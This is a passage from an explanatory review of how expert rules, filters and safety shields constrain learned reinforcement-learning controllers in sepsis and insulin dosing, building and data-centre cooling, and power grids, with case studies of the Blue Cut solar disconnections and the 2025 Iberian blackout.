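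Delphi's recommendations came with explanations written by a language model, and a convincing explanation can make a dose seem safer. The panel spent an average of 12.1 seconds on Delphi's suggestions and 4.2 seconds on the doctors' decisions. Tao and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of reflection, but the panel may simply have had more to read. Panel members most often rejected Delphi's advice because it left out key factors (30 per cent), while safety concerns accounted for 10 per cent. Ratings from eight doctors can indicate whether advice looks reasonable, but they can't establish that patients would do better on it.

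### Staying close to past treatment

A learned model of sepsis is least reliable for conditions and doses that rarely appear in its data. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called OGSRL. A component called the guardian learns which combinations of patient state and treatment occur in the records, and training limits how often the policy may produce other combinations. Earlier methods discouraged unusual treatments, but a series of ordinary treatments can still lead a simulated patient into a condition unlike any in the data.

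The guardian's limits come from data. Experts contributed only two: blood oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent and urine output of at least 0.5 mL per kg an hour. Yan and colleagues trained policies with and without each kind of limit, using records of 18,923 intensive-care stays:

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Average reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 73.5 | 6.32% |
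| No limits | Almost 0% | 7.4 | – |
| Expert limits only | Almost 0% | 7.7 | – |
| Guardian only | 57% | 112.3 | 2.32% |
| Guardian and expert limits | 55% | 111.0 | 1.38% |

The policy with only the expert limits reduced the number of states with low oxygen or low urine output. But its treatments almost never matched the doctors', and its reward was about a tenth of theirs. It had moved into regions where the model's predictions were unreliable. The policy would have looked like an improvement if judged only by violations of the two limits.

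The guardian accounted for most of the drop in estimated mortality. Adding the expert limits lowered it by a further percentage point, although results varied by about half a point between training runs. With a cautious method called conservative Q-learning, however, the guardian raised estimated mortality from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent, even though it also raised agreement with doctors from 79 to 91 per cent.

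Yan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a policy trained this way will probably stay within the recorded region for a chosen number of steps. The proof covers a particular mathematical form of the guardian, but the experiments used a faster approximation.

Keeping a policy close to the records also keeps it close to the mistakes in them. In Festor's data, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the relevant decisions. A guardian trained on those data would classify this as normal treatment, whereas an expert rule could flag it despite how common it is.

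### Filtering the finished policy

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) uses four expert rules from the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that publishes treatment advice. Penalties discourage the system from breaking these rules during training, and a filter then checks each decision against them before the system carries it out.

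On ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from MIMIC-III, the policy broke the rules in 22.88 per cent of cases after the first stage, the lowest rate of all the methods compared. The filter cut this to 0.41 per cent and changed about 21 per cent of the policy's decisions.

These results show that penalties alone left many violations and that the filter enforced its rules. They are little evidence of how patients would fare, because the filter and the score used the same four constraints. The policy's simulated survival rate of 78.4 per cent comes from the first stage, before the filter changed a fifth of the decisions, and those changes could raise or lower it.

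Other benchmarks have a similar limitation. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures safety in sepsis by counting how many of three written criteria a patient violates at each decision, with all three weighted equally by default.

### Eight insulin policies and new patients

Diabetes allows a better test, because a simulator can calculate a patient's glucose under any dose. Kwon and colleagues trained policies with eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms for three treatment groups: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. Each group included children, adolescents and adults.

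For each combination, a policy learned from a single simulated patient, one day at a time. Kwon and colleagues then tested it for seven days on nine patients it had never met, who differed in how they absorbed and responded to insulin. Their main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The last three columns show how many percentage points the shield added for the unseen patients:

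| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Gain, type 1 | Gain, type 2 with pump | Gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
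| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in the healthy range on new patients. A loss of 10 points means 2.4 more hours a day outside that range. The eighth, PCPO, had failed to learn a good policy even for its training patient. The shield raised time in range in 22 of the 24 comparisons and recovered most or all of the loss in several of them.

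### How the insulin shield decides

The shield combines expert rules with a learned model that predicts each patient's glucose. What it does depends on the current reading:

- Below 60 mg/dL, an expert rule strongly favours 15 grams of sugar and penalises all insulin.
- From 60 up to 80, the shield makes no prediction and relies on the policy, because noise had made it recommend sugar too often.
- At 80 or above, the learned model predicts the effect of the policy's likeliest insulin doses, each combined with every meal size. The shield penalises a choice if predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper limit set a little under 180.

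Another expert rule penalises larger insulin doses when glucose is between 70 and 180. With or without the shield, the simulator also blocks insulin when glucose is below 70 and limits how often patients can inject or eat. These checks make the gap between 60 and 80 less dangerous in the simulator than it would be in a system without them.

The penalties are finite, so this shield is a soft constraint. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an action's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent. A penalty of 5 lowers the chance of the dangerous dose to about 6 per cent, and a penalty of 10 to 0.04 per cent. But if the policy had given the dangerous dose 99.9 per cent, a penalty of 5 would leave it at 87 per cent. This helps explain why the shield did little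 for PCPO, whose policies were poor to begin with.

Kwon and colleagues prove a safety bound for choices the shield permits. If the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL, a predicted minimum of 80 means true glucose will rarely fall below 70. The bound covers only the doses the shield examines and depends on the model's accuracy. In the main accuracy test, the typical error was about 4 mg/dL. In a separate test on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. The 10 mg/dL margin looks too small for those five groups.

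### Where the shields did harm

Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield made only of fixed rules, similar to the safety features in commercial insulin pumps. When glucose is below 70 mg/dL, the shield gives sugar and blocks insulin. It also blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and requires insulin when glucose is above 250 unless the patient already has enough active insulin. The results below are for two algorithms in type 1 diabetes. The risk index combines the dangers of high and low glucose, and lower is better.

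| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO, predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, predictive shield | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |

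The fixed rules performed best on low glucose alone, but they caused so much high glucose that the overall risk rose. Blocking insulin let glucose climb, and large corrections could then push it too low, which triggered more sugar.

The predictive shield caused some harm too. For patients with type 2 diabetes and no pump, it made glucose swing more widely under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, and high-glucose events rose from less than 1 per cent to between 1.8 and 3.6 per cent. Low-glucose events and the risk index fell for all three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues attribute the wider swings to rescue sugar, which raises glucose suddenly, and consider them an acceptable trade-off for avoiding dangerous lows.

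These results are stronger evidence than the sepsis studies provide because they measure what happened to each simulated patient's glucose, including harms that one set of rules caused while preventing others. But the conditions were favourable, because the policy and the glucose model were both given the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and the main tests assumed that patients followed every accepted recommendation. When patients accepted only half of the recommendations in a further test, the shield still helped all eight algorithms by 2 to 5 points, although these figures use the penalty strength that worked best for each algorithm. The researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the predictions wrong.

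### When the forbidden treatment is the right one

Some patients need a treatment that a general rule forbids. After certain brain haemorrhages, for example, the arteries in the brain tighten, and doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure very high, which Scenario B would classify as a hazard. Festor and colleagues also suspect that some doctors tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, and that the records include dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment.

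Tao and colleagues similarly criticise methods that penalise rarely used treatments, because such methods may prevent the policy from choosing an unusual treatment that would work. The OGSRL guardian carries the same risk, since new treatments don't appear in old records. A guideline can also be wrong for most patients, as the tight glucose targets of the 2000s were.

The override rate does not measure how serious this problem is. Zhang and Mi's filter changed about 21 per cent of decisions, and Kwon's predictive shield intervened in 28 to 34 per cent for every algorithm except PCPO, but each change may have prevented an overdose or blocked a useful treatment. In a simulator, researchers could run the same patient twice from the moment of the intervention, once with the shield's choice and once with the policy's, whereas hospital records contain only the treatment the patient received.

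A warning would suit scenario B better than a ban, because a doctor who knows about the brain haemorrhage can override it. A system that acts without a doctor would need the exception written into the rule and the diagnosis recorded correctly.

### Evidence from patients

There is more hospital evidence on alerts than on dosing policies. A 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, describes a study of TREWS, a learned system that warns staff about possible sepsis but leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor. The study covered more than 590,000 patient visits. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In an independent test, another widely used alert, the Epic Sepsis Model, detected only 33 per cent of sepsis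 cases, and only 12 per cent of its warnings were correct.

*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, concludes that policies like the AI Clinician still need careful validation and prospective evaluation in new patients before hospitals use them. As an intermediate step, the York and Imperial team planned to have doctors use the AI Clinician in a realistic mock intensive-care unit. This can show, without putting patients at risk, whether doctors notice and reject a dangerous recommendation.

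A simple expert rule for diabetes has worked in a trial with patients. In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013), Richard Bergenstal and colleagues tested pumps that stop delivering insulin when glucose falls to a set threshold. Patients had less hypoglycemia at night, and their long-term average glucose did not rise. The rule only pauses insulin, whereas the fixed-rule shield in Kwon's simulations also forced patients to take sugar and large corrective doses.

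## Rules on learned controllers in buildings and power grids

Learned controllers have run the cooling in real buildings for months, whereas researchers have tested the sepsis policies only on past records and in simulation. Cooling is a relatively safe first application because the building's ordinary controls can take over at any time. Researchers have tested learned controllers for power grids mostly in simulators. But grids have long relied on another kind of expert constraint, protective settings that automatically disconnect equipment, and the records of what these settings did are unusually detailed.

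### Cooling two sites under 83 limits

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building controls supplier. The two sites were a university plant that cooled several buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In plants like these, chillers cool the water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A program with fixed rules normally sets how many chillers and pumps run and how cold the water is made.

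The learned controller could change 12 of these settings every five minutes, and its reward was the energy used, counted as a negative number. The researchers, Trane and the facility managers drew up 59 limits on the settings and 24 on later sensor readings. A program can enforce a limit on a setting, such as the temperature requested from a chiller, by never sending a forbidden value. A limit on the water temperature over the next 15 minutes is harder to enforce, because the result also depends on the weather and the people in the building. The controller therefore worked in four steps:

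1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all the limits on settings.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use for each combination, and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor would reach.
3. It discarded a combination if the average prediction plus the networks' standard deviation exceeded a limit.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5 per cent of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain combination instead.

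Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C) and the networks predict 44.2 °F on average. The combination passes if the standard deviation is 0.5 °F and fails if it is 1.0 °F. This check protects against cases where the networks' predictions differ widely, but not against errors they share. The limits on settings were hard constraints, while the limits on readings held only if the predictions were right, and the managers tolerated small violations.

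The learned controller and the fixed rules alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane had already tuned the fixed rules, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant. Luo and colleagues show how often readings stayed within their limits at only one site, where the learned controller did about as well as the fixed rules.

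### Limits the managers had never written down

The facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits were also complicated. One maximum temperature depended on six other quantities, some read from sensors and others chosen by the managers.

The first list of limits was too strict. At some steps no combination of settings met all of them, and the researchers had to work out with Trane which limits contradicted each other. They found other mistakes by comparing the learned controller with the fixed-rule one. Several times the limits had stopped the learned controller from choosing an action that the fixed-rule controller had taken, so Trane relaxed those limits. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. Some limits were also wrong because they used different units from the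 sensors.

All these mistakes were found because they interfered with operation or showed up in a comparison. A missing limit would not have stopped the controller, just as a missing hospital alert does not interrupt a doctor. Luo and colleagues describe no missing limits, so the trials give little idea of how many there were.

The fixed rules had rarely varied some settings, so networks trained on their records learned to predict from the weather and the demand and to ignore the settings. These networks scored well on past data, but they gave every combination of settings the same prediction, so they were useless for deciding which combinations to discard. The researchers found the problem by testing the networks on a few dozen relationships that cooling experts knew, for example that running too many chillers at low demand wastes energy. They then chose the networks' inputs by hand and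 trained only on data from the learned controller.

Some decisions relied entirely on expert rules. A set of written rules determined how many chillers to run, because a chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

The learned controller also learned to compensate for a mismatch between temperature sensors. The 45 °F limit applied to a sensor on the main supply pipe, but each chiller followed its own sensor, which in one case read 2 degrees higher. The controller learned to request 47 °F from that chiller, which brought the main sensor to 45. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the main sensor is accurate. If the main sensor reads 2 degrees too low, the water is really at 47 and the limit has failed because of an input error, yet the reward is higher for the warmer water in both cases.

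The fixed rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the learned controller take over. Control returned to the fixed rules automatically if a reading broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no permitted settings remained. Staff could also switch back whenever they were uncomfortable with a recommendation, and Trane then had to turn the switch on again by hand. The arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, except that a Simplex supervisor intervenes while recovery is still certain, whereas one of the triggers here was a violation that had already happened. Such a late response is acceptable when the only harm is that a shopping centre gets too warm.

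### Later use in data centres

Since 2021, Meta has used a learned policy to decide how much air its fans supply to servers. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the policy learned in a simulator based on the building's physics because learning in the real building could have overheated the servers. The policy controls only the airflow, while the permitted ranges for temperature (18 to 30 °C) and humidity (13 to 80 per cent) stay fixed. In one pilot region, it cut the fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent on average. In 2024 Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

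Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a commercial data centre's past records. It then controlled the cooling units there for a total of 2,000 hours, saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy and broke no safety limit. Yet its temperature limits were soft. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the reward subtracts a multiple of

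ln(1 + exp(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature and ρ the limit. This comes to 0.05 when the aisle is 3 degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 when it is 3 degrees above. The penalty starts before the limit, which encourages the policy to keep a margin, but a large enough energy saving could still outweigh it. Two thousand hours without a violation is good evidence for the conditions that occurred in those hours. It is weaker evidence for a heatwave or a broken cooling unit. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes another system that corrected the policy's actions after it had chosen them. This reduced temperature violations far more than penalties in the reward did.

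### Line limits, voltage limits and cascades

Current heats a power line, and a line that gets too hot stretches and sags, perhaps into a tree. Every line therefore has a current limit, and its loading is the current as a percentage of that limit. Protective equipment disconnects a line that stays overloaded, and the power then flows through the remaining lines. If three identical lines each run at 70 per cent and one disconnects, the other two rise to 105 per cent each. They may then disconnect as well, turning a single fault into a cascade.

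Voltage has to stay within a band. If it is too high, it damages equipment, and if it is too low, many machines draw more current or stop. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. A local shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage, and a surplus raises it.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same difficulty as in the cooling trials. Designers can easily limit what a controller requests from a generator, but it is much harder to ensure that the resulting voltages and line flows are safe, because the equations that connect them are nonlinear. Su and colleagues found that tests on real equipment are rare and mostly take place in low-risk settings such as buildings.

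### A setting that passes the approximate check

Take one line from a power station to a town, and ignore its resistance. The power P and reactive power Q that reach the town are

P = V₁V₂ sin δ / x

Q = (V₁V₂ cos δ − V₂²) / x

V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the station and the town, as fractions of the normal voltage. δ is the angle by which the town's voltage wave lags behind the station's. x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. Power is in units of 100 MW. The current is √(P² + Q²) / V₂.

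Solving such equations for a whole grid takes repeated corrections, so engineers often use a linear approximation. It assumes every voltage is at its normal value, ignores reactive power and replaces sin δ with δ, which leaves P = δ / x. A computer can solve the linear version very quickly for thousands of possible faults.

Suppose x is 0.2, the station holds its voltage at 1, and the town needs 95 MW of power and 20 units (megavars) of reactive power. The two checks give different answers:

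| | Linear approximation | Full equations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current in the line | 95% | 104% | At most 100% |
| Voltage at the town | 100% (assumed) | 94% | At least 95% |

The setting passes the approximate check with 5 per cent to spare, but it breaks both limits. Reactive power takes up part of the line's capacity. It also lowers the voltage at the town, so delivering the same power takes more current.

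An engineer could add a safety margin and allow at most 90 MW. The current would then be 98 per cent of its limit, but the voltage would still be below 95 per cent. A margin on power does not reliably protect the voltage, because the linear equation does not include voltage. Supplying the 20 megavars from equipment in the town would solve both problems. At the full 95 MW, the current would fall to 97 per cent and the voltage would rise to 98 per cent. A controller that plans with the linear equation cannot find this remedy.

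### A shield for a simulated grid

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield in Grid2Op, a simulator that uses the full equations. The policy can either do nothing or disconnect one line, which can help by redirecting power away from an overloaded line. Before each action, the shield simulates one step ahead and rejects the action if any line would exceed its limit.

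Malik gives two accounts of what the shield does after rejecting an action. In the main text, it looks for a safe action close to the rejected one, but in the appendix it does nothing. The difference matters because doing nothing is not always safe. If a storm has just brought down one power line and overloaded another, doing nothing leaves the overload in place.

Malik trained the policies on a small grid. In the stress test, that grid lost a line. In the other test, the policies ran a larger grid that they had not been trained on. "Flat" policies choose detailed grid actions directly, while "hierarchical" ones choose from the menu. A loading above 1 exceeds the limit.

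| Test | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Actions rejected per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost line | Flat, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | – |
| Lost line | Flat, shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Lost line | Hierarchical, shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Unseen large grid | Flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | – |
| Unseen large grid | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
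| Unseen large grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | – |
| Unseen large grid | Hierarchical, shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a lost line, the flat policy with the shield still reached an average peak loading of 1.14, although Malik says the line limit holds however bad the policy is. A one-step check does not keep the grid in a winning region, where a safe action is always available. To do that, the shield would have had to check beforehand whether the grid could survive losing a line.

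With the hierarchical policy, the shield intervened only about once every four runs of the stress test, so it cannot have contributed much directly. The stress test did not include that policy without a shield, so the effects of the policy and the shield cannot be separated.

On the large grid, adding the shield to the hierarchical policy lowered the peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, which is clearer evidence for the shield. But the flat policy survived every run there with neither a shield nor a hierarchy, so these results don't show that a policy needs either one to cope with a new grid. This grid may have needed little control. Malik did not rule that out by testing a controller that always does nothing. On another unseen grid, the hierarchical policy with the shield survived 190 of 200 steps on average, with no other controller for comparison.

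The shield also had a perfect model, because it used the same simulator as the test. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute. If engineers chose the linear approximation, the shield could miss overloads like the one in the town example.

### Solar farms and a false reading

Grids already contain huge numbers of simple guards. The following two incidents show what expert rules can do without a learned controller.

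On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused short circuits on high-voltage lines. Line protection cleared the most serious one in about 0.04 seconds without disconnecting any solar farm from the grid, but solar farms across the region still stopped supplying nearly 1,200 MW. NERC, which writes and enforces reliability standards for North American grids, explains why in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

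About 700 MW of solar output was lost because inverters, the devices that convert a solar panel's output to alternating current, measured a grid frequency below 57 hertz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. An inverter calculates the frequency from the voltage wave, which a short circuit can shift suddenly. If an inverter timed a single cycle, a shift of about 19 degrees would be enough to make 60 hertz look like 57.

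The false reading led to a loss of power because manufacturers had misread NERC's standard. The standard required generators to stay connected within a range of frequencies and allowed them to disconnect outside it if their equipment needed protection. But a table in the standard listed "instantaneous trip" at 57 hertz and below, and manufacturers took this as a requirement, so they set the inverters to disconnect within 10 milliseconds. The remedy was to wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, which is much longer than a disturbance like this one lasts.

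Inverters supplying about another 450 MW paused because the voltage fell below 90 per cent of normal, and took about two minutes to resume. Some manufacturers believed that the standard permitted such pauses. The inverters also had to pass certification tests based on a standard for small generators on local networks, whose requirements conflicted with those of the main grid. Changing a number was not always enough to correct the rule. One manufacturer estimated that 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage.

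Once engineers knew what to look for, they found ten more such events in the nine months after the first. Large losses continued for years. In March 2024, according to WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, a short circuit led to the loss of 1,046 MW from 28 solar and wind units.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes it to several interacting causes. Voltage was already unsteady that morning. Many renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power when the voltage changed, and operators had to switch other voltage-control equipment by hand.

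Generators then began to disconnect. Spain lost 355 MW at 12:32:57, 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and brought other plants closer to their disconnection thresholds. By 12:33:21 the peninsula had separated from the rest of the European grid.

Power Magazine reports that Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, which left a margin of 5 kV at most. The panel also found that some plants had thresholds below the required level. But it could not establish why most of the units lost early on had disconnected, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, so it is not known how much of the cascade was due to wrong settings. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, recommended reviewing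 these settings to prevent further incorrect disconnections.

The rule for falling frequency worked correctly but did not help either. Automatic systems cut off customers, which is the standard response to a shortage of generation. But the emergency was high voltage, and cutting demand can raise voltage further. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which two Spanish power companies funded, makes this point about such systems in general. Malik's shield has a similar gap because it checks line loading but not voltage.

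### Why devices with the same rule fail together

In both incidents, the action that protected each device could make conditions worse for the others. Disconnecting a generator at low frequency lowers the frequency further, and disconnecting one that absorbs reactive power raises the voltage. A test on a single device would not reveal this, because one solar farm barely affects the grid.

Mistaken disconnections are a much larger problem when many generators share the same settings. Suppose 100 solar farms supply 12 MW each, and during a short circuit each has a 1 per cent chance of disconnecting by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the grid loses 12 MW on average and almost never more than 60 MW. If all the farms use the same rule and receive the same distorted wave, the grid has a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,200 MW at once. The average loss is still 12 MW, but the grid now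 needs about 1,200 MW in reserve instead of 60 MW. Learned controllers for thousands of batteries would carry the same risk if they all used the same shield. Different thresholds and delays would spread the disconnections out, though each setting would still have to be safe.

Engineers know the equations of a power line far better than doctors know how a particular patient will respond to insulin. They can also repeat an accident, whereas doctors cannot go back and give a past patient a different dose. After the Blue Cut fire, manufacturers fed the recorded voltage wave into their inverters and reproduced the false reading. These advantages depend on good records, which the Iberian investigators did not have for every plant.

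A wrong dosing rule harms patients one by one, so a doctor may have time to notice and intervene. A power grid can fail too quickly for that. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation from the European grid, which was too short for any operator to review the settings. Engineers therefore have to find such errors beforehand by simulating many devices together and including faulty readings in the tests.
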